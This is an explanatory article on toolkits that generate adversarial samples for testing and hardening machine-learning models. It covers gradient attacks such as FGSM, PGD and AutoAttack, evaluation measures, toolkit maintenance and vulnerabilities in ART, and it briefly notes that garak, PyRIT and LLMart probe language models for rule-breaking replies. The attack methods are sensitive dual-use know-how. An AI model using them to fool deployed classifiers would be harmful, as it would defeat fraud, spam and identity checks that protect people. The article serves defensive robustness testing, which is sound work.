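# Adversarial sample toolkits for testing and hardening deployed models

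## Adversarial samples and why deployed models are tested with them

An adversarial sample, which much of the literature calls an "adversarial example", is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that names the animal in a picture. The network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human. An adversarial sample can also be a spam email with a few words swapped or a malicious PDF with some harmless objects added.

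Open software libraries, or toolkits, generate such samples in bulk. One example is AdvBox, from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Security engineers run these toolkits against deployed models, meaning models in service together with the preprocessing, thresholds and interface around them.

### How researchers found them

Adversarial samples were first used against spam filters. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) credit Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, with showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Two papers from 2013 turned this approach into a general method by using the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output fastest.

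One of the two, from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017 online copy of a 2013 conference paper), attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file and turned the counts into a score. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. With the threshold set so that the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the model, but trained a copy of it on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks looked much safer in the same test because their score was nearly flat over wide regions, which left the attacker's search with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the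 search towards legitimate files, it got past the neural networks far more often.

The other paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a label they had chosen, and found one for every image and network they tried. In one set of everyday photographs, changes too small for the eye to notice made the classifier label every image "ostrich". On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

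Samples made against one model also fooled others, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, then tested the second on samples made against the first. Only 5.9% fooled it. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, 43% did, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Because samples can transfer, keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it from attack.

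### Why small changes are enough

A linear classifier gives a simple example of the mechanism. Suppose it multiplies each of 100 features by a weight, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.1 or -0.1, and a certain input scores 0.5, a yes by a fairly wide margin.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The attacker lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A hundred changes reduce it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the answer flips to "no", though no single feature has changed much.

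If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, most of the moves cancel out. The typical shift is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, which leaves the score around 0.4 to 0.6. For the score to reach zero, at least 75 of the 100 tosses would have to lower it, which happens about three times in ten million. The classifier would therefore pass a test that uses random noise, even though an attacker who knows the signs of the weights would beat it every time.

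Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features, an average weight of size m, and a move of size ε on each feature, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows in proportion to n, while moves with random signs give a shift that grows only with the square root of n. The worst-case shift is 10 times larger than the random one at 100 features, and about 388 times larger for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, if the weights are of similar size.

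Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial samples, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. To test this, they moved every pixel by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign, a method they named the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.25, the error of a plain logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. That step is large on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily. The same step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits. A similar network trained on images with random noise of that size still misclassified 86.2%.

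The success of a one-step linear attack on deep networks is good evidence that near-linearity matters, but it does not rule out other causes, and later work has proposed some. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered training images so that a standard model assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new network on the results. The whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see.

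Not every adversarial sample works that way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, identify "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one trained model. They built samples that did not transfer to sister models, then applied mild rotations, crops and colour changes. About 86% returned to the correct label, whereas samples from a standard attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. A third account starts from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so changing one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable, but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect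 it may be the main cause, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Testers can work without settling the question, though the variety of possible causes makes a single cure for all adversarial samples look unlikely.

### Distances, budgets and threat models

"Small change" needs a number. Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvBox*, the paper that describes Baidu's toolkit, list the three distances in common use:

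- l0 counts how many features changed.
- l2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any one feature.

The attack on the 100-feature classifier changed every feature by 0.1, so its l0 distance is 100, its l2 distance is 1.0 and its l-infinity distance is 0.1. Another attack could change only six features, by 1.0 each. That would lower the score by 0.6 and also flip the answer, with an l0 distance of 6, an l2 distance of about 2.4 and an l-infinity distance of 1.0. The second attack is smaller by l0 distance but larger by the other two.

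The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the stated distance. Its value depends on the scale of the data. Image researchers often write l-infinity budgets such as 8/255, which lets every pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 0.03. Budgets for other kinds of data can be quite different, as with the PDF detectors, where the budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add.

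A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. (Biggio and Roli instead call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at particular inputs or users, and "error-specific" when it seeks a chosen wrong answer.) A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers, which may come with confidence scores. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the type of model but not its weights. White-box tests are meant to measure the worst case, according to the taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US standards institute NIST (2025), though they may look unrealistic for a service that keeps its weights private.

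The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input at the time of use to mislead a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns the wrong thing. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its weights or architecture. In privacy attacks, the attacker tries to recover information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain person's record.

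### Three measures from one small test

Suppose an image classifier labels eight of ten test pictures correctly. The team testing it then runs an untargeted attack on those eight, with a stated distance and budget. The attack makes the classifier mislabel six of them, and it still labels the other two correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8 of 10 unaltered inputs right | 80% |
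| Robust accuracy | 2 of 10 inputs still right under attack | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 6 of 8 attempted inputs flipped | 75% |

The two pictures that the model got wrong from the start count against robust accuracy, since an attacker can leave them as they are. The attack success rate here excludes them because the team never attacked them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the whole dataset. With that denominator, the same test gives 8 of 10, or 80%, if the two original errors count as successes, and 6 of 10, or 60%, if only the flips count. A success rate without its denominator is close to useless for comparing two toolkits or two models. The rate also depends on the attack's goal. If the attack had been targeted and the model had given only three of the six flipped pictures the chosen label, the rate would have been 3 of 8, or 37.5%.

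Unlike clean accuracy, robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was. A stronger attack within the same budget might make the model misclassify one of the two pictures it still got right, which would lower the figure to 10%, but no attack could raise it. The measured number is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness on those pictures.

A single accuracy figure measured under attack covers only one attack budget. Biggio and Roli recommend running attacks of increasing strength and plotting accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls from there. A classifier with higher clean accuracy may lose accuracy faster than another as the budget grows, so a team that looked only at clean accuracy could pick the one that is weaker under attack.

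### What the tests are for

Ordinary testing assumes that inputs in service will resemble those in the test set. Biggio and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, because that person chooses the inputs. Spammers, for example, moved their text into images around 2005 to escape text filters, then added random noise to the images once filters could detect them. Biggio and Roli call waiting for each new trick "reactive" security and recommend simulating attacks before deployment instead.

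Attackers do target deployed models. NIST reports that the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face-recognition checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. It also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial samples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation. A test confined to tiny, gradient-guided changes can therefore miss the crude alterations that fraudsters use. Regulation is another reason to test, because the European AI Act, as Cinà and colleagues note, sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

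Baidu's Chinese documentation for AdvBox lists three uses for the datasets of adversarial samples that the toolkit generates. The first is feature statistics, which means measuring what the attacks changed across many samples. The second is attacking new AI applications, so that a team can learn how a system it has not yet tested responds. The third is hardening "business AI models" (业务AI模型), meaning the production models that run inside a company's products. Hardening a model means making it harder to fool, for instance by adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial samples paired with their correct labels.

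## Choosing a toolkit

A team could write its own code for a simple attack such as the fast gradient sign method, which needs only a few lines. Stronger attacks have more settings and are easier to get wrong. A faulty attack gives no error message but finds few adversarial samples, so the model looks robust. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives this problem as a reason for CleverHans, one of the earliest toolkits. Shared code at least lets two teams run the same attack.

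### The parts most toolkits share

Every attack needs a model, a rule for what counts as success, a way to measure the size of the change to the input, and a search procedure. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) gives each of these its own module, and most general toolkits have a similar layout.

The model goes inside a wrapper, a thin layer of code that gives every model the same few functions, whichever framework its developers used. The wrapper limits which attacks a team can run. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the wrappers in ART, a large library that IBM started. The basic wrapper returns only predictions, which is enough for black-box attacks. One extension adds gradients for white-box attacks, and another exposes the activations inside a neural network. A team that has only a prediction function can wrap it, but can then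 run only the black-box attacks.

The wrapper also needs the valid range of the input and any preprocessing that the service applies. If a service subtracts an average brightness of 120 from every pixel before passing the image to the network, and the tester leaves this step out of the wrapper, the network receives inputs that are 120 steps too bright. The test then doesn't measure the model as deployed. Testers can quickly check for such errors by sending a few hundred ordinary inputs through both the wrapper and the service and comparing the outputs.

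An attack object takes the wrapped model and settings such as the budget, the step size and the number of steps. It alters each input until the result meets the success criterion or the steps run out. The usual criterion is any wrong label, but early Foolbox offered four others:

- the right label drops out of the model's top k answers;
- the right label's probability falls below a threshold;
- the model gives a wrong label chosen beforehand;
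- the chosen label's probability rises above a threshold.

The criterion for a successful attack should match how the service uses the model's output. If a payment system blocks transactions that score above 0.9 for fraud, an attacker succeeds by lowering a score from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the model's top prediction is still fraud.

Some toolkits also include defences, detectors that flag suspicious inputs while the service runs, and measures of robustness, which can disagree. In Papernot and colleagues' sample report for CleverHans, the tester fixes the budget at an ε of 0.3 and states the accuracy under attack. Rauber and colleagues instead had Foolbox search for the smallest change that fooled the model on each input, and averaged the sizes of those changes.

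Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on three pictures are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12, while model B takes a change of 0.04 on each. Model A has the higher average, 0.05 against 0.04, but if the attacker's budget (the largest change allowed) is 0.03, model B gets all three pictures right and model A only one. A team whose threat model fixes a budget should report accuracy at that budget. The smallest changes are still worth storing because the team can use them to calculate accuracy at any other budget.

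### AdvBox in detail

AdvBox divides the same parts into three classes, according to Goodman and colleagues. The Model class is the wrapper and computes predictions and gradients. The Attack class holds the search methods and their distance measures. The Adversary class stores the original input, the target label if there is one, and the adversarial sample once the attack finds it. AdvBox accepts a sample if the model misclassifies it.

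In AdvBox's 2018 documentation, Goodman and colleagues show the classes at work on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, in the Keras framework:

1. Load the classifier in prediction mode, along with a test picture of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Build the wrapper. It needs the model's input, its logits (the raw scores before their conversion to probabilities), the pixel range of 0 to 255, and the averages of 104, 116 and 123 that ResNet50 expects the tester to subtract from the three colour channels.
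3. Create a fast gradient sign attack on the wrapped model, with a step size of 1 on the pixel scale.
4. Run the attack on an Adversary object that holds the picture, and read the adversarial sample from the same object.
5. Convert the sample to whole-number pixel values and display it beside the original.

The conversion in step 5 can undo an attack, because the search works with fractions of a brightness step and an ordinary image file can't store them. Papernot and colleagues note that some successful changes are too small for 8-bit values to capture, so the tester should run the model again on the converted picture before counting the attack as a success.

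Baidu has since extended AdvBox into a family of sub-projects. Baidu's *Advbox Family* page describes the first three below, and Goodman and colleagues describe the fourth:

- AdvSDK is a lightweight generator of adversarial samples for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own deep-learning framework.
- AdversarialBox is the main generator. It works with PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, Caffe2, MXNet, Keras and TensorFlow, and includes a command-line tool that attacks a model through queries alone. Baidu built it on the first version of Foolbox.
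- AdvDetect looks for adversarial samples in large volumes of data.
- Perceptron is a benchmark for image classifiers, object detectors and cloud services. Besides one optimised attack, it applies noise, blur, brightness changes, rotation and simulated bad weather.

The family also includes demonstrations, such as a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from an object detector.

The documentation is a weak point. An undated catalogue on Edwin Wenink's website calls it incomplete and not very user-friendly. The catalogue also reports that AdvDetect's home page was an empty file and that finding all the advertised attacks in the code takes some effort. Published attack counts vary accordingly, with ten in the 2018 documentation, six for AdversarialBox in the 2020 paper, and twelve in a 2026 survey of repositories.

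The best reason to choose AdvBox today is that the model is built in PaddlePaddle, which neither the Foolbox paper nor ART's documentation lists as a supported framework. For a PyTorch model, Foolbox offers the same basic design with more attacks and better documentation.

### How the other general toolkits differ

CleverHans began as a set of reference implementations of published attacks, which researchers could use to compare results. Version 2.1.0 had eleven attack methods and one defence, adversarial training. A correctly written attack can still get stuck and miss an adversarial example, so Papernot and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that users could be assured that high accuracy meant a robust model. Rauber and colleagues wrote that finding the smallest change to an input that fools a model is close to impossible in practice, so testers should run as many attacks as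 they can and keep the smallest change found. The same attack can also differ in strength from one library to another.

Foolbox contains attacks but no defences. Rauber and colleagues sorted the attacks by whether they need gradients, scores such as probabilities, or only the final label. Foolbox could also take predictions from one model and gradients from another, which helps when the deployed model has no usable gradient but the team can train a similar one that does.

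ART is the broadest of the general toolkits. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (ART's name for privacy attacks on training data). ART's documentation covers images, tables, audio and video, and models from scikit-learn and XGBoost as well as neural networks. The defences include input filters, detectors and adversarial training methods, though a defence's inclusion in a library is not evidence that it works. Other modules certify robustness, which means proving that no input change within a given limit can alter the model's prediction.

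A toolkit with broad support takes more work to maintain. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet and added support for version 8 and later of YOLO, a family of object detectors. ART's documentation has continued to list MXNet, so release notes are a safer guide to compatibility than a project's home page.

SecML-Torch is a smaller library for PyTorch models. The SecML-Torch (2024) documentation lists separate packages for the permitted manipulations, the optimisation method and the trackers that record an attack's progress. A tester can therefore change what the attacker may do without rewriting the optimisation method, and can check the trackers' records when an attack fails unexpectedly.

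Counterfit, from Microsoft, is a command-line tool that runs attacks from other libraries, including ART. It suits security staff who want to test a model through its predictions without writing much code. Many of its attacks are the same code that an ART user would run, so the large number of attacks is weak evidence of its independence.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted the attacks and defences in 28 repositories and classified each repository by recent activity. The table lists their figures alongside the types of data and model access each toolkit mainly handles. "Active" means the main branch had at least one commit (a recorded code change) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

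| Toolkit | Data | Access needed | Attacks | Defences | Last commit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBox | Images | Gradients or queries | 12 | 5 | 2022 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | Mostly images | Mostly gradients | 18 | 1 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | Mostly images | Gradients, scores or labels | 55 | 0 | 2024 | Inactive |
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | Gradients, scores or labels | 74 | 37 | 2025 | Active |
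| SecML-Torch | Inputs to PyTorch models | Mostly gradients | 5 | 0 | 2025 | Active |
| Counterfit | Images, tables, text | Mostly queries | 82 | 0 | 2025 | Inactive |

### Specialist tools

General toolkits grew up around images, where almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid picture. Other kinds of data have stricter rules, and some tools serve a single field:

- TextAttack alters text, and can also prepare data and train models.
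- URET covers tables and other structured inputs, with 23 attacks.
- *secml-malware* (2021) tests classifiers of Windows malware, with and without gradients.
- torchattacks offers PyTorch image attacks with preset values, such as a budget of 8/255 and ten steps for one standard attack.
- AdvSecureNet runs computer-vision attacks and adversarial training across several graphics processors, and takes its settings from a file that teams can share.

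Preset values save time, but they set a threat model that the tester may never have considered. A budget of 8/255, for example, is not based on what the attackers of a particular service can do.

garak, PyRIT and LLMart are tools for testing language models. An attack on an image classifier tries to change a correct label by altering the image only slightly. With a chatbot, there is often no single correct reply and no limit on how much the attacker can change the prompt, so an attack succeeds if the reply breaks a rule, for instance by revealing confidential text. garak and PyRIT therefore send many prompts and score the replies, sometimes with a second language model. LLMart is closer to the older toolkits because it can use a model's gradients to search for text that triggers a chosen reply. All three are of little use to a team with an image classifier or a fraud model.

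### Which tools still receive maintenance

A toolkit depends on frameworks that change every few months, and new attacks make old test results less informative. Owotogbe and colleagues studied how long such toolkits are kept up to date. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and found 334 more candidates. After reading through these, they kept 17 and rejected 317, mostly because they were tutorials, one-off research scripts, duplicates or unrelated software.

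Five of the resulting 28 tools were active on 21 January 2026: ART, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL, SecML-Torch and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and PromptBench's owners had archived it. Counterfit and TextAttack count as inactive because their last commits, though made in 2025, came before the cutoff of 25 July 2025.

The researchers also estimated how long a tool stays active, counting it as inactive once it goes 180 days without a commit. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which let them include the five tools that were still active when the study ended. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, and the estimated chance of remaining active for five years was about 30%.

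The same paper gives a median of 34.7 months elsewhere. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower one counts only up to the last commit and leaves out the waiting period. Both are based on only 27 projects, too few to predict what will happen to a particular tool.

Popularity was a poor guide to maintenance. CleverHans had 108 contributors and 6,402 stars (GitHub bookmarks), the most stars of any tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023. Foolbox had 2,936 stars and 32 contributors, and its last commit was in 2024. AdvBox had 1,409 stars and 12 contributors, and its last commit was in 2022. Because users rarely remove stars, yearly additions are more informative than totals. AdvBox gained 338 stars in 2020 and only 28 in 2025.

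Owotogbe and colleagues caution that "inactive" does not mean unusable or abandoned. A mature library may need few changes, or its maintainers may work on another branch. An old attack is still a valid test if it runs correctly on a team's model. The label is a reason to try the library with the team's current framework before building a test programme around it.

Even active projects can be slow to help users. ART's maintainers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, across 903 closed issues. Releases can also lag behind the code. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed version 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, as ART's newest release, although the project had averaged roughly one release every five weeks over its history.

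### The toolkit as a dependency

A robustness test runs other people's code and loads model files, often on a machine that can reach valuable data, so security teams should treat the toolkit like any other outside software. A recent flaw in ART illustrates the risk.

*CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports a flaw in ART through version 1.20.1. The flaw is in the component for Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs in sequence on a cluster. This component loads PyTorch model files without the option that restricts them to weights. Such files use Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as data. An attacker who can place a malicious file where the job looks for its model, or redirect the job to one, can run any code on the machine that performs the test.

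Sources rate the severity differently. As of June 2026, NIST had not scored the flaw in its NVD record. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) entry rates it high, while releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page rates it critical, at 9.8 out of 10. The same page lists two more flaws in the Kubeflow component, also at 9.8. In both, the code passes text settings to a Python function that executes them. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* confirms one of these flaws, in which the dangerous settings are the names of the loss function and the optimiser. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also scores that flaw 9.8 in its *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) entry.

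Red Hat's entry, last changed on 8 July 2026, still had the status "new", and neither it nor the NVD record named a fixed version. Teams should assume that every release through 1.20.1 is vulnerable and look for a newer one before they install ART. A team that calls ART's attacks from its own scripts and never runs the Kubeflow component avoids these three routes, but opening an untrusted model file with an unrestricted loader is dangerous in any toolkit.

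Isolation limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The tests should run in a container or virtual machine that holds copies of the model and the test data, has no production passwords, and can reach nothing on the network except the system under test. The team should load only model files that it made or whose origin it has checked, preferably in a format that stores only weights. It should also check settings that come from outside, such as a model's name or an input size, before passing them to the toolkit.

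Pinning means fixing the exact version of the toolkit and of every library it uses. It protects against unexpected updates and keeps results comparable. CleverHans's developers raised the first part of its version number whenever a bug fix changed a benchmark result, and Rauber and colleagues advised comparing two models only with Foolbox versions whose numbers matched in the first two parts. However, a pinned version keeps its security flaws, so a team should check the vulnerability records on a fixed schedule and rerun a reference test after each upgrade to see whether the results have changed.

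For every result that supports a safety or compliance decision, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the repository, the exact version or commit, the date, the framework version, the settings and the tool's maintenance status. An auditor can then repeat the test even if the project has since disappeared.

### A selection procedure

The choice becomes easier if the team rules out unsuitable tools in a fixed order:

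1. **Data type.** Write down what an attacker could change in the input, and drop tools that can't make such changes or keep the result valid.
2. **Framework.** Drop tools that can't wrap the model in its current version. Converting the model is possible, but the converted copy must give the same answers.
3. **Access.** Decide whether the test will use gradients, scores or only labels, and keep tools with attacks for each case in the threat model.
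4. **Maintenance.** Check the latest release, recent commits and open vulnerabilities, then run a small trial on the team's own model.

One example is a service that labels users' photographs with a PyTorch classifier. The attacker can change any pixel, so every general toolkit passes the first step. Using PyTorch rules out few toolkits, although it removes AdvBox's main advantage. The team has the weights and wants a white-box test. Outsiders see only the label, so the team also needs attacks that work from labels alone, which Foolbox and ART both include.

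ART passes the maintenance check more easily if the team leaves out the Kubeflow component. The team could sensibly use ART as its main toolkit and run the same white-box attack in Foolbox or SecML-Torch as a cross-check. If one library's attack fools the classifier on far more pictures than the other's under the same budget, the team should look for a mistake in the weaker test before trusting either result. If the classifier ran on TensorFlow 1, the team would need an ART release from before 1.20.0 or a converted model.

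Consider a fraud model that scores card payments with XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees. Each tree compares features, such as the payment amount, with thresholds, and its output changes only when a feature crosses one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack, which rules out SecML-Torch's usual methods and most of CleverHans. ART can wrap XGBoost models and attack them through their predictions. It also includes a method that checks how large a change an ensemble of trees is certain to withstand (Nicolae et al.).

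ART alone is not enough for the fraud model, because a general attack may alter columns that a fraudster can't change, such as account age or payment history. The team needs either its own code to restrict the changes or a tool such as URET that supports such limits. URET had only two contributors and 22 commits, the last in 2024, so a team that adopts it should expect to maintain its own copy.

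## Generating samples from the model's gradients and checking that the attack worked

An owner who holds the weights should start with white-box attacks, because they take little compute and are usually the strongest. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every input number at once. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so a tester who saw only the model's scores and changed one number at a time would need more than 150,000 queries to estimate the same gradient.

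A failed white-box attack is also better evidence of robustness than a failed query-only attack, because a weaker attack makes the model look more robust. Query-only attacks still help check the gradients.

### One step and many steps

Every gradient attack needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

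x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇ₓ J, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The tester computes the loss, runs one backward pass, multiplies the signs by ε, adds the result to the input and clips it to the valid range. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

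The method is exact for a two-class linear model, whose gradient signs are the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x, and a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, therefore takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

x_next = P(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_now, y)))

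The step size is α, and P projects any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. With an l-infinity budget, this means clipping each feature separately.

An example input has two features and starts at (0.50, 0.20). The budget is 0.03, so the first feature may range from 0.47 to 0.53 and the second from 0.17 to 0.23. The step size is 0.02, and the gradient signs are (+, −) at both steps.

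1. The first step adds 0.02 to the first feature and subtracts 0.02 from the second, giving (0.52, 0.18). Both values are within the budget.
2. The second step gives (0.54, 0.16). Both values are now outside the budget, and clipping takes them back to (0.53, 0.17).

The fast gradient sign method would have reached the same point in one step, because the signs never changed. If the signs at (0.52, 0.18) had been (+, +), PGD would have moved to (0.54, 0.20) and clipped to (0.53, 0.20). The one-step method would still have ended at (0.53, 0.17), where the loss may be lower.

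PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original input. Papernot and colleagues explain that restarting from many such points explores more of the loss. The tester counts the attack as successful on an input if any restart succeeds.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD is a fixed-budget attack that searches for any adversarial sample within the budget. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are minimum-change attacks that search for the adversarial sample nearest the original input.

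DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear around the current point, moves straight to the closest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. On a linear classifier, one move is enough. The 100-feature classifier from the first section had weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and an input that scored 0.5. Its weight vector has length 1, so the boundary is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 away in l2 distance, and the shortest route changes each feature by 0.05. The earlier attack changed each feature by 0.1, twice as much as necessary. DeepFool works only as an untargeted attack.

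Carlini and Wagner turn the search into a single sum that the attack makes as small as possible:

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the input, f is zero or less exactly when the model misclassifies the altered input, and c sets the weight given to misclassification relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the best solution is to change nothing, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needs. The attack therefore tries several values of c, narrowing the range each time. Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as powerful but often much slower than others.

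### AutoAttack and why it became the standard test

PGD's results depend heavily on its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies three weaknesses in standard PGD. The step size is fixed, the attack doesn't account for how many steps remain, and it doesn't adjust when progress stops.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it found no better point during a whole stretch at the same step size. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the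 models.

Cross-entropy can also fail when a model's logits are too far apart. Suppose a model with three classes gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. The probability of the correct class is about 0.67. If the model's developers multiply all the logits by 1,000, the model's answers stay the same, but this probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD can't use it to decide how to change the picture. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant.

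They therefore proposed a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The formula needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four. Testers of a two-class model such as a spam filter can use the difference between the two logits, though rescaling can distort that loss too.

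AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two older attacks:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-change attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the picture, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

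AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones, and an input counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

A fixed set of attacks became the standard mainly because of those gaps. Researchers who proposed a defence had been choosing and tuning the attacks against it, so poor tuning made their defence look stronger. AutoAttack leaves them almost nothing to tune, which makes results comparable across defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes its use in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then covered more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack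 as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

A team may not always need all four parts. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the parts one by one in tests on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows their results for an adversarially trained model and for a model whose defence depends on misleading gradients, both with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

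| Parts in use | Attack success, adversarially trained model | Passes per picture, same model | Attack success, model with misleading gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained model, the last two parts found nothing new and took most of the computing time. On the other model, Square Attack added about 11 points. The first two parts are therefore sensible for routine tests during development. The full set belongs in the first test of any new defence and in the test before release, when a team can't yet assume its gradients are sound.

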